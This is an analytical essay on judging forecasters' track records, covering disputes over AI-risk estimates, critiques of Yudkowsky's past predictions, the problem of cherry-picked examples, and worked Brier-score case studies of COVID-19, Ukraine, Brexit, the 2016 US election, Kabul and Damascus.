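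People who distrust forecasts can still disagree about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that restrict AI development. Taleb and colleagues conclude that where survival is at stake and risks are systemic, people should demand "evidence of no harm" before going ahead. Anyone who thinks AI poses such risks could start from the same doubts and argue for restrictions.

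### Misses that favour higher estimates

People who think AI risk is high also cite forecasters' failures, because sceptics can defend the superforecasters' low median estimate in the XPT by citing their accuracy elsewhere. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* prompted this argument. One reply disputed the claim that superforecasters beat experts, on the grounds that the main study behind it had combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods.

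The more common response is that superforecasters have been wrong about AI. The best evidence for this is Todd's comparison of superforecasters with AI experts. One participant in an online discussion, who considers superintelligent AI more like a new species than a normal technology, concluded that superforecasters' views on AI should prompt "basically no update". This person argued that a good record counts only in the exact domain where a forecaster earned it, and that superforecasters have a bad record on AI benchmarks. They described the superforecasters they had talked to as reasonable people who knew little about AI and relied on the low historical rate of extinctions from new technology.

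These misses concern AI, unlike those on Brexit and Kabul, and they bear somewhat on the risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 than if it progresses slowly. If superforecasters assumed slow progress and their extinction estimate is equally sensitive to speed, correcting the mistake would raise that estimate from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3% and far below 20%. Justifying a larger increase would require showing that superforecasters misjudge what powerful AI would do.

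Under the "literal domain" rule, the AI experts have no relevant record either, because predicting benchmark scores is a different domain from predicting extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. The respondents tended to be junior people who expected a high risk of AI catastrophe. They understood the pace of AI better than many superforecasters had, but their forecasts of catastrophe are just as untested.

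The participant who dismissed superforecasters also said that AI specialists deserve more trust because they make better arguments. Someone replied that this is partly circular, since a person who already finds the case for AI risk convincing will tend to think its opponents argue badly. The participant acknowledged relying on their own views, but thought that judging the arguments for oneself is a legitimate way to decide whom to trust. That is legitimate, but it makes the forecasting record almost irrelevant, because anyone persuaded by the arguments doesn't need forecasters' misses as evidence.

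Another forum post, *Is it so much to ask*, draws the same line as Narayanan and Kapoor, but its writer keeps a personal estimate. The writer relies on Metaculus for elections but finds the combined forecasts of existential risk suspect, partly because some differ from one another more than tenfold. The writer trusts their own numbers more, while admitting that these agree with some of the combined forecasts only by chance. The reasons for distrusting the combined forecasts apply equally to one person's estimate, which has no better track record.

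Some of this can be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to check, as the XPT's 2030 questions resolve, whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views on long-term existential risk. The comparison would cover every question due by then, including those on which nothing dramatic happened.

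## The argument that chosen examples prove nothing either way

People on both sides pick past forecasts that suit them, and some observers conclude that forecasts picked this way shouldn't count as evidence. On this view, forecasters have a track record only if they wrote down a whole set of forecasts in advance and somebody scored every one. A forecaster using the name Jotto999 made the case in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), starting with an imaginary financial pundit. The pundit keeps warning of trouble ahead in the markets, adds that nobody can know when recessions will come, and takes credit whenever share prices fall.

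Jotto999 set four conditions for a real track record. The forecaster must register the forecasts in advance, word them so clearly that people later agree on whether the event happened, and give numbers so that others can check calibration. The forecaster must also make enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

The post was aimed at Eliezer Yudkowsky. In spring 2022 he had mocked Metaculus forecasters for slowly bringing forward their expected date for an early form of general-purpose AI, implying that he had seen this coming years before. He had not published his own forecast on the question. Jotto999 wrote that Yudkowsky had claimed a great forecasting record, but changed "claimed" to "implied" after a reader objected that Yudkowsky had never said so.

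In April, after the Metaculus date moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky wondered aloud whether a forecast of what Metaculus would predict in three years would be saner. A month later the date moved closer by a similar amount, and he claimed his remark as a successful advance prediction. One reader answered that if the date had not moved, he could have said he was only asking a question. Another thought most Metaculus users would also have predicted such a shift within three years. If he had written down a probability in April, it would have answered both objections.

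Yudkowsky said he avoided stating probabilities because he feared they would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know how good his intuitions were without testing them. Jotto999 also responded to the objection that short-term questions can't reveal long-term judgement, saying that perhaps nobody can forecast AI thirty years ahead, but anyone who can is more likely to be among people who are calibrated over three years. This is a reason to prefer some forecasters to others, but it leaves open whether even the best of them can forecast well thirty years ahead.

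### What the strict definition leaves out

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that the strict definition excludes most of what we know about how well people think. The chemist Linus Pauling made great discoveries and later argued badly for huge doses of vitamin C. Neither would count as part of his track record, because he didn't state either as probabilities. Bensinger guessed that a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks from each influential person would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well they reason about advanced AI.

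That figure is a guess, but the strict definition does leave very little evidence. A later reviewer who agreed with Jotto999's main point said that few people in the rationalist community have a significant forecasting record, and that the post focused too much on one man.

Bensinger also accused Jotto999 of applying the standard unevenly. Jotto999 had objected when Yudkowsky cited successes that nobody had scored, but then shared a post by Ben Garfinkel about Yudkowsky's failures, which nobody had scored either. Jotto999 answered that the failures weren't a track record, but that it is fair to point out things someone seems to have got wrong if he implies he is good at anticipating events and has no scored record. Bensinger found this much easier to defend than the original complaint.

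A few clear failures refute a forecaster's claim to be always right and weaken a claim to exceptional foresight. They can't show that he is a worse forecaster than other people, because that also depends on how often he was right and how often the others were wrong.

### Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failures

Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in June 2022. Yudkowsky had recently begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject.

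Garfinkel offered six examples and considered the first two fairly clear-cut. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. Two years later he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called the next three examples disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky was confident that a few programmers with little computing power could produce an AI that abruptly transformed the world, but AI progress since then has required enormous computing power. Yudkowsky also treated his early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, and later relied on theorems about rational choice that critics think are little help in predicting how AI systems will behave. The last example was Yudkowsky's failure to publicly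 take this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel headed the list "some cherry-picked examples" and wrote that a more comprehensive overview would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. In a footnote, he said that cherry-picking from someone's record is normally bad, even when the writer admits to it, but he hoped it was fair when the person is highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes.

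After a long argument in the comments, Garfinkel described how he had made the list. Some years earlier he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the field. They gave him the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He first meant to argue this, and picked the examples that came to mind immediately. Then he realised that he couldn't show these were Yudkowsky's main guiding beliefs, and that with more thought he might want to add successes. He didn't want to spend time on a thorough accounting, so he dropped any claim that the examples were representative and called them cherry-picked. He regretted leaving this explanation out of the post, because readers needed it to judge how much the examples showed.

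But Garfinkel maintained that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. This claim about Yudkowsky's general tendency needs a representative sample, which Garfinkel had just said he didn't have.

One critic was confident they could write a more damaging post of the same kind about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement in which much of this argument took place. The critic added that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his early views, and that the 2001 forecast had been presented as only a guess. Garfinkel replied that hardly anyone of that age concludes that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then spends years working to prevent it. The belief also closely resembled the one Yudkowsky now held about AI. The point about rarity is Garfinkel's best defence because it addresses how many other people would look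 equally bad if their records were searched in the same way, although neither he nor the critic searched anyone else's.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. He argued that if nobody could write such a post about someone, that is almost always because the person has never made big claims. Lists of failures therefore favour people who keep quiet or repeat the prevailing view, he argued, until everyone is deferring to people who are deferring to others. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he would correct for that and still follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's.

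Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be an unusually innovative thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. He later added that the first person to take the lab-leak theory of COVID-19 seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and that being too confident can lead someone to adopt an idea early. This distinction matters a great deal here because people were arguing over whether the risk is 5% or 99%. But it doesn't remove Ngo's worry about the method, since someone who makes many bold claims gives a critic more failures to choose from.

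### When an admitted list of failures is still informative

A list of failures can be good evidence if readers know how many predictions the critic searched and what rule the critic used to choose among them. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable, with 10% of confident predictions failing, or unreliable, with 40% failing. A critic then presents five failures. The table gives the odds the reader should now accept, assuming the predictions fail independently.

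| Predictions searched | The critic found exactly five failures and lists them all | The critic lists five failures and may have found more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 135 to 1 that the forecaster is unreliable | 224 to 1 that the forecaster is unreliable |
| 20 | 2.3 to 1 that the forecaster is unreliable | 22 to 1 that the forecaster is unreliable |
| 50 | 82,000 to 1 that the forecaster is reliable | 1.8 to 1 that the forecaster is unreliable |

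In the middle column, each failure is four times as likely to come from the unreliable forecaster (0.4/0.1), and each success is two-thirds as likely (0.6/0.9). With ten predictions, the odds that the forecaster is unreliable are 4⁵ × (2/3)⁵, or about 135 to 1. With fifty predictions there are 45 successes, and the odds fall to 4⁵ × (2/3)⁴⁵, or about 1 to 82,000, so a record with the same five failures is now strong evidence that the forecaster is reliable. In the right-hand column, the reader knows only that there were at least five failures. An unreliable forecaster is almost certain to have that many in fifty predictions, but a reliable one has a 57% chance of doing so, so the list is very weak evidence of unreliability.

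When the post came out, Garfinkel's readers didn't know how he had chosen the examples or how many predictions he had searched through. He later explained that he had used roughly "whatever came to mind after wide reading", but he didn't give a number. Yudkowsky has written a vast amount, so the search was probably large, which weakens the list. The list is also weaker because Yudkowsky's predictions about nanotechnology and AI came from similar ways of thinking and may well have failed together. Knowing the number searched would also partly answer Ngo's objection, because readers could then allow for some people making many more predictions than others.

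The economics paper *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a similar problem, in which a sender decides which data to show a receiver. Receivers learn less when they cannot check what the sender left out or how much data the sender had. Evidence can partly make up for this if its most informative outcomes are much more likely under one explanation than another. Garfinkel's defence of the nanotechnology example depends on this condition. If reliable forecasters almost never make a mistake like that, a single case is informative even after a long search for examples.

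Selected data aren't always worse than random data. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the highest results from a large sample with the same number of results drawn at random, and found that either can be more informative, depending on how the data are distributed. If a hostile critic reads a thousand of someone's predictions and the worst one is only slightly wrong, that one prediction is strong evidence that the forecaster is accurate.

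Critics may also have their own reasons to stop handpicking examples. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models one side proposing a policy and the other responding, and finds that both prefer random to strategic selection when the responder is poorly informed. Garfinkel was especially concerned about newcomers who knew little of the field. The model isn't about forecasting, but by analogy, twenty of Yudkowsky's predictions drawn at random might have persuaded these newcomers more than six chosen ones, with much less work than a full accounting of his predictions.

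### Luu's outside list

In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu tried to avoid choosing the forecasters himself. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions he could find and check. He gave reasons for leaving out six people. For example, the physicist Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly too far in the future, and the only ones Luu could easily find from the musician Laurie Anderson were song lyrics that had allegedly foretold the September 11 attacks. He also tried to avoid choosing among one person's predictions. With a book by the physicist Michio Kaku, he graded every prediction from the beginning until he stopped reading, about halfway through.

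Kaku scored 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The other five forecasters' predictions were too vague, too few or too distant for a firm percentage.

Kurzweil's score shows that people can disagree about a forecaster's record even when the grader uses a list compiled by someone else. His business partner Peter Diamandis had credited him with 127 correct or "essentially correct" predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found 4 correct out of 59. If those 59 were among the 147, Kurzweil would score only 63% even if all the others were correct, so Luu and Diamandis must also disagree about what counts as correct.

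Luu had a similar dispute with Holden Karnofsky, who wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserve any trust. In *the track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky judged the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein "mediocre" as a group but not hopeless. Luu objected that Karnofsky had left near misses out of the count instead of counting them as misses.

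Everyone on the Wikipedia list did badly, so Luu took accurate predictors from memory for comparison: the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. He acknowledged that this could introduce several biases, including survivorship bias, since people remember the predictors who turned out to be right. He thought survivorship bias was unlikely in Yegge's case, because Yegge had stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. That is a sensible check, though Luu gives no count of the later predictions. He explains that good predictors know their subjects deeply and study their own mistakes. This explanation depends heavily on the examples he remembered, though his finding that the listed futurists did badly does not.

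Caplan is the most awkward case for the strict definition. He has won all 23 of the bets he reports. Their terms were precise enough to satisfy Jotto999, who named him as someone people would be right to fear betting against. But Luu observes that Caplan mostly takes the safe side of bets that other people shouldn't have offered, and that someone using this method can't predict a big change until it is already very likely. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won because Britain left a month after the deadline, on 31 January 2020.

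## What forecasters said before the six events most often cited

The exact terms of a forecast can decide whether it counts as right. Caplan, for example, won his bet on the European Union because Britain left a month after the deadline. People who cite famous hits and misses seldom give the terms. For each case, it helps to ask who made the forecast, what the exact question was, what probability they gave and how long before the event, what others were saying at the time, and what the same forecasters said on related questions.

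Forecasts of COVID-19 and Ukraine, usually cited as successes, were not consistently better than forecasts of the other four events, usually cited as failures. Superforecasters gave Brexit a much higher probability than the rapid spread of COVID-19, and Metaculus scored better on the fall of Kabul than on the invasion of Ukraine.

### COVID-19

Metaculus users, superforecasters and rationalist bloggers all wrote about the coronavirus in early 2020, and people who call the pandemic a forecasting success don't always say whose forecasts they mean.

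On 24 January 2020, a top Metaculus forecaster with the username traviswfisher posted a prediction about the new virus. Metaculus later publicised it, and people still cite it as evidence that somebody foresaw the pandemic. But many people post comments on the site, and Metaculus chose this one after learning how the outbreak had gone.

Three days later the site opened a question to everyone. Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred before* (2020) asked for the number of infections before 2021 and accepted answers between 50,000 and 1 billion. The range shows that whoever wrote the question took a global pandemic seriously in January. Forecasters may not have expected one, since anyone who thought the outbreak would die out soon could put nearly all their probability at the bottom of the range. The site counts 334 forecasters, but some may have joined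 after whole countries had locked down, because the question stayed open until 28 March.

Superforecasters did badly on a more precise question. That April, Alexander wrote that on 20 February they had given a 3% chance of there being more than 200,000 cases a month later. The world had about 76,000 confirmed cases on the day of the forecast and passed 200,000 a couple of days before the month was up. A 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94 when the event happens, close to the worst possible score of 1.

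Superforecasters could have given the 3% and still thought a pandemic possible, since one could take longer than a month to reach 200,000 confirmed cases. Most known cases were in China, where the outbreak was slowing, so the total could only grow that fast if the virus spread quickly elsewhere. Superforecasters badly underestimated how quickly it would spread in other countries. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that some of their published comments also assumed other countries could easily match China's low death toll.

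### Whether LessWrong was early

LessWrong users mostly wrote posts without stating probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. In the December 2025 audit cited earlier against the rationalists' claim, Yarrow Bouchard instead compared the dates and tone of the posts with what other people were doing.

Much of the public was already worried in January. In a Morning Consult poll of 24–26 January, 37% of Americans said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. In an Ipsos poll of 27–28 January, 49% of Canadians said the virus posed a high or very high threat to the world, but only 16% said it posed one to themselves and their families. Shops in New York and several other North American cities sold out of face masks that month.

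According to Bouchard, the oldest LessWrong post tagged with covid-19 came well after masks began to sell out. Its author, a self-described prepper, was cautious and recommended vitamins. The next post appeared on 5 February 2020, and posts expressed serious worry only in the second half of the month. By then others were acting. Santa Clara county, in Silicon Valley, declared a local health emergency on 10 February. The S&P 500 share index fell about 7.5% between 14 and 25 February. San Francisco, which is close to several rationalist organisations, declared an emergency on 25 February, the same day as the CDC's warning. The next day, Canada's health minister told people to stockpile food and medicine.

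LessWrong's most prominent warning followed on 28 February, and in it the author congratulated the site on being ahead. The warning had appeared on a blog on 27 February, and the author had apparently written part of it on 26 February, a day after the CDC's warning. Bouchard called the story of LessWrong's foresight a myth, but claimed less in the discussion, saying that the site was at most a week behind and that the evidence wasn't good enough to be sure it was behind at all.

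A commenter, Linch, accused Bouchard of cherry-picking data. Linch pointed to the Metaculus comment of 24 January, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum two days later and Linch's own comment of 27 January, all published before the *New York Times* report that the audit relied on. Bouchard answered that anyone could find a few such examples in a large group of people. Linch asked why the same objection didn't apply to a single newspaper article, given that other reports that February were less alarming.

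Linch had a point, because the audit uses some of the earliest alarms from the outside world but gives most weight to LessWrong's most prominent warning. A few people in or near the rationalist community were about a week ahead of the *New York Times* if the earliest warnings are compared, but LessWrong was three days behind the CDC if the most prominent ones are. Linch's examples don't support the claim about LessWrong either, since the first two appeared on other sites.

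Linch found the polls much stronger than Bouchard's other evidence. A pollster asks a broad sample, so nobody can pick out the worried people afterwards. But nobody polled LessWrong users, so there is no LessWrong figure to compare with the 37%. Bouchard also noted that respondents gave surprisingly high answers about Ebola and Zika, though not nearly as high as for COVID-19. Some of the 37% presumably worry about every new virus, and they deserve little credit for worrying about COVID-19.

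People disagreed partly over which groups LessWrong was supposed to have outperformed. One commenter agreed with Bouchard that the danger was glaringly obvious by 28 February, but said that most of the English-speaking public had missed it. The commenter therefore thought LessWrong deserved credit for doing much better than the public, even if it did no better than virologists or preppers. Linch thought rationalists had been slower than Taiwanese officials, and perhaps the Taiwanese public, but doubted that they had been slower than officials or the public in Europe and the United States.

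Another commenter had heard a different claim, that rationalists were unusually willing to act on a small chance of disaster. The example was Wei Dai, a LessWrong user who made 700% by betting that the virus would be a big deal. Dai's warning came after the *New York Times* article, so it wasn't early by Bouchard's measure, but the profit means that market prices did not yet fully reflect the risk. Because the claim is about actions, the dates of posts can't test it. Somebody would need to know how many other rationalists traded on their forecasts that year and how many of them lost money.

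The rationalists' record on related questions is mixed, judging by the closely connected effective altruism movement. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher who belonged to that movement, said in April 2020 that many of its members had been well ahead of most non-experts in recognising the threat. But he found much of what they said next overconfident. After reading the papers of the British government's scientific advisers, he concluded that the advisers had been weeks ahead of the members criticising them. He also complained that people who recommended cloth masks seemed to ignore a trial in which health workers given cloth masks did worse than a control group, though he granted that the trial was hard to interpret because many people in the control group wore medical masks.

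### Ukraine

Metaculus opened the question *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* on 11 December 2021, and 1,157 forecasters took part. Accounts of the combined forecast seem to conflict. Hickman puts it at 45% on 28 January, less than four weeks before the invasion, while *Predicting a global catastrophe* reports that it was above 50% by 18 January.

Other people noted the figure on other days. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), published just after the invasion, lists five readings. Alexander gives another in *Ukraine Warcasting*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The political writer Richard Hanania posted Metaculus' number alongside his own forecasts throughout February.

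| Date | Metaculus forecast of an invasion | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | Metaculus |
| 15 December | 34% | Hickman |
| 18 January | 52% | Metaculus |
| 28 January | 45% | Hickman |
| 31 January | 44% | Astral Codex Ten |
| 2 February | 49% | Hanania |
| 11 February | 70% | Hickman |
| 12 February | 65% | Metaculus |
| 16 February | 60% | Hanania |
| 19 February | 75–76% | Metaculus, Hanania |
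| 21 February | 83% | Hanania |
| 22 February | 89% | Metaculus |

Both accounts are right. The forecast passed 50% in mid-January, fell back below it for at least several days, jumped on 11 February and then dropped by about ten points before the final climb. The January fall came while American and Russian officials were holding talks, and the February one around the time Russia said it was withdrawing some troops. Metaculus described the forecast as "steadily increasing", but the five readings it gave rise steadily only because none falls on a date when the forecast had dipped. Someone could quote the 18 January forecast to show that Metaculus forecasters expected the war five weeks ahead, or the 28 January forecast to show that they were still doubtful four weeks ahead.

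Metaculus also gives each question a baseline score, on which higher is better and a forecaster who says 50% every day gets zero. The combined forecast of the invasion scored −6.1, so over the life of the question it did somewhat worse than a constant forecast of 50%. That isn't a fair test of skill, because a forecaster who began from how rarely countries invade their neighbours would have started far below 50% and scored even worse. The combined forecast also did better than the average participant. But the negative score does show that the forecast became impressive only in the last two weeks.

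The site also published a forecast that gave more weight to forecasters with good track records. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*, a post written less than a week before the war, put this weighted forecast at 65% and the ordinary median at 79%. Their Brier scores are 0.12 and 0.04, so on that day the forecasters with the best records did worse than the crowd. This is only one question, but it counts against citing Ukraine as evidence that a good track record carries over to unusual events.

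#### Other forecasts of the invasion

Other platforms asked different questions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, and counted separatist-held parts of the Donbas as Ukrainian territory. Its final forecast was 89%. On Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the Good Judgment Project's successor company, Nick-Nolan (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would accuse Russian forces of invading by 31 May 2022, with three "yes" answers depending on where the troops went. The page shows a final forecast of 100% for the correct answer, but the question stayed open until the invasion was under way.

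Alexander thought Metaculus looked better than the superforecasters, but he couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to the wording of the questions. A question with a May deadline should get a lower probability than one with a December deadline, unless an attack after May is very unlikely. He noted that some people would call a later attack unlikely because Russia couldn't keep so many troops on the border indefinitely. If they were right, the questions were similar enough to compare, but without that assumption he found the comparison hard to judge.

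Prediction markets were slower. Manifold, where people bet play money, stood at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the war. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reports an apology from Insight Prediction, whose market was at only 78% on the eve of the invasion after nearly $400,000 in trades. A single trader had bought the vast majority of the "no" shares, so the price partly reflected how much money one person was willing to lose rather than the combined view of many people.

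The American government had been warning of an attack since early December, when an intelligence report described plans for an invasion with 175,000 troops. Forecasters who said 35% that month had read about these plans and doubted that Russia would carry them out. On the day Biden said he was convinced that Russia had decided to attack, Metaculus's weighted forecast was still 65%. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was reassuring people almost until the invasion, and only 35% of Ukrainians polled three days beforehand expected one. Metaculus did much better than most Ukrainians and many pundits, but it was never ahead of the American government, the most important public source.

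Individual forecasters varied more than the platforms did. In a 2022 interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville recalled saying "probably not" in January because an invasion made no sense to him. He thought his mistake was assuming that Vladimir Putin saw the situation as he did. Clay Graubard, who runs a forecasting website, put the probability at 62% at the start of January, lowered it during the talks, raised it to 88% at the beginning of February and reached 99% about three days before the war. By the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question, far more than a tournament forecaster with hundreds of questions can spare. De Neufville admired the result but still thought 99% was risky, because something unforeseen could have stopped the invasion.

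### Whether Kyiv would fall

The same forecasters did much worse on whether Kyiv would fall. On the first day of the war, Metaculus users gave as much as a 90% chance that Russia would take the city by 1 April. The forecast was down to 69% by 28 February, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) lists it at 14% two weeks later. Russia never took Kyiv. The 90% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.42 for the site's December forecast of a 35% chance of invasion.

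Forecasters were slower to lower their estimates on a broader question, whether at least three of six big Ukrainian cities would fall by 1 June. They put the chance at 71% on 28 February, 70% on 14 March and 53% on 21 March, and had lowered it to 5% by 18 April, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Russia took two of the six, Kherson and Mariupol. Forecasters were right to doubt that the war would spread quickly. On 28 February, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that Russia would invade another country that year, and Metaculus' *Will Russia invade any country other than Ukraine in 2022?* (2022) resolved as "no".

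Experts were also wrong about Kyiv. De Neufville recalled that the American government had reportedly expected the city to fall within four days. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report for the think tank CSIS, O'Brien argues that analysts foresaw the attack but grossly overestimated the Russian army, and that their certainty was as remarkable as their mistake. O'Brien thinks the mistake did damage because governments that expected Ukraine to lose quickly saw little point in sending it weapons.

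Alexander noticed that people who were right about whether Russia would invade Ukraine tended to be wrong about how well Ukraine would resist, and vice versa. The strategist Edward Luttwak saw that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, and inferred that Putin wouldn't try. Hanania consistently put the probability of an invasion 12 to 18 points higher than Metaculus did, but he also expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

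The pattern makes sense because anyone who thinks an invasion will be easy has a reason to think it will happen. Hanania suspects that Putin also expected an easy victory, in which case some people predicted the war correctly because they shared his mistake. A correct forecast of the invasion is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Hanania had correctly expected Kabul to fall, and he thinks he wrongly expected the same of Kyiv partly because he probably learned too much from that success.

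### Brexit

Superforecasters reportedly gave Leave a 23% chance of winning before the referendum of 23 June 2016, in which 52% of voters chose to leave the European Union. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.59, which is poor for a single question, though the result alone can't show that the 23% probability was wrong.

A better criticism than calling the referendum a forecasting failure is that anyone could have got about the same forecast from a betting site. On the eve of the vote, bookmakers' odds also implied a chance of roughly one in four for Leave. Opinion polls were much closer to even, and someone who relied on them alone would have scored better. If the superforecasters made a mistake, it was probably to share the widespread belief that voters would turn back to the status quo at the last moment. That belief is right in many referendums, but whether it justified a forecast as low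 as 23% depends on how often it had failed before, which one vote can't show.

### The 2016 US election

Gardner's *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse* reports that in the last days before the election, most analysts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 95% chance of winning. Gardner co-wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, so he had a stake in defending forecasters. Those figures leave Donald Trump a 5% to 30% chance, and calling all of these forecasts a "miss" ignores the difference between them. A forecaster who said 30% gave Trump six times the chance that one who said 5% did, and the Brier scores are 0.49 for the 30% forecast and 0.90 for the 5% forecast.

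Gardner also points out that Clinton won the popular vote, and that slightly higher black turnout in three states would have made her president. In that case people would have praised the same forecasts. He suspects, but doesn't know, that the forecasts affected the result. Commentators quoted an 80% chance and then talked as if Clinton had already won, which may have persuaded some of her supporters to stay at home.

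### Kabul, 2021

In May 2021, Hanania gave a 55% chance that the Taliban would take Kabul by the end of the year. Metaculus' *Will the Taliban capture the Presidential Palace in Kabul by 2026-09-11?* (2021) had a deadline five years away, and Hanania recalls that the site's forecast was 60% until a week before the city fell on 15 August. In a July newsletter, superforecasters gave Kabul a 6% chance of falling before September, but the host of We Are Not Saved had found no superforecast of how long the government would last.

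The 60% covers a much longer period than the 6%, so it is not as much better as it looks. If the risk was the same on every day of those five years, a 60% chance by 2026 means only about a 3% chance before September 2021. Both sets of forecasters may have been equally surprised by the speed of the collapse. Because of the long deadline, Metaculus still received a baseline score of 0.5 on this question, higher than its score for the invasion of Ukraine.

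Intelligence agencies also misjudged the speed. On 12 August, Lister (2021), in *A Taliban victory would be a major win for the global jihadist*, reported that their worst case that week was a fall within 30 days. Kabul fell three days later. Sullivan (2015), in *The Coming Fall of Kabul*, predicted the fall six years too early. The final forecast on Metaculus' *When will the Taliban take Kabul?* was only a day out, and the final forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Will Ashraf Ghani either flee Afghanistan or cease to be its president* was 100% that the Afghan president would go. By the time of these final forecasts, people could watch the Taliban approaching the city.

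### Damascus, 2024

Days before Assad fled on 8 December, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that he would be gone by the end of the year. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, slightly worse than the site's first forecasts of the invasion of Ukraine, which people usually count as a success.

Calling this a miss also leaves out a long series of false alarms. In December 2011 Frederic Hof, a State Department official, told Congress that Assad's government was a "dead man walking". In January 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, said Assad had no more than a few weeks left. Assad stayed in power for almost thirteen more years. Someone who predicted each January from 2012 onwards that Assad would fall that year would have been wrong twelve times before being right in 2024. Forecasters who remembered those predictions had good reason to be cautious when the rebels advanced again, although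 this time their caution made the forecast worse.

The table gives the main forecast in each case, with two for COVID-19 because superforecasters and LessWrong users did such different things.

| Case | Who forecast | What exactly they forecast | Probability and lead time | What others said at the time | The same forecasters on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Superforecasters | More than 200,000 cases by 20 March 2020 | 3%, one month before | Many leading experts thought a pandemic likely | Some expected other countries to repeat China's low death toll |
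| COVID-19 | LessWrong users | Nothing precise; posts told readers to prepare | No probability; the main warning came on 28 February 2020 | The CDC had warned Americans three days earlier | Lewis found their neighbours in effective altruism overconfident about policy |
| Ukraine | Metaculus users | Russia invades Ukrainian territory before 2023 | 35% at 74 days, 52% at 37 days, 45% at 27 days, 89% at 2 days | The US government warned of an attack; Zelensky reassured Ukrainians | Up to 90% that Kyiv would fall by 1 April 2022; it didn't |
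| Brexit | Superforecasters | Leave wins the referendum | 23%, before the vote | Bookmakers gave about the same; polls were close | None reported |
| US election, 2016 | Most analysts, according to Gardner | Trump wins | 5–30%, in the last days | Commentators talked as if Clinton had won | Polls had Clinton ahead nationally, and she won the popular vote |
| Kabul | Metaculus users | The Taliban capture the presidential palace by September 2026 | 60%, a week before | Superforecasters in July: 6% for a fall before September 2021 | Final forecast of the date was one day out |
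| Damascus | Metaculus users | Assad is no longer president on 31 December 2024 | 30%, days before | Officials had wrongly predicted his fall since 2011 | None reported |

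## Why judging forecasters only on surprise events misleads

All six of the famous cases are events that happened. Scoring forecasters only on such events favours people who give everything a high probability, even if they know nothing.

Suppose two people answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether particular wars, coups and epidemics will happen, and 50 of the events do. One forecaster is calibrated and gives a 32% chance to 100 of the events, of which 32 happen, and a 2% chance to the other 900, of which 18 happen. The other is an alarmist who gives every event a 50% chance.

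| Questions scored | Calibrated forecaster's Brier score | Alarmist's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.25 |
| The 50 events that happened | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| The 950 events that didn't | 0.008 | 0.25 |

On the 100 riskier questions, the calibrated forecaster's squared errors add up to 32 × 0.68² + 68 × 0.32² = 21.8. On the other 900, they add up to 18 × 0.98² + 882 × 0.02² = 17.6. The average over all 1,000 questions is 0.039, less than a sixth of the alarmist's score. On the 50 events alone, only the first term of each sum remains, and the average rises to 0.64. The alarmist now wins easily, despite having had no idea which 50 events would happen. Someone who said 100% every time would do even better on those 50 events, with a perfect score of 0, but would score 0.95 on the full list.

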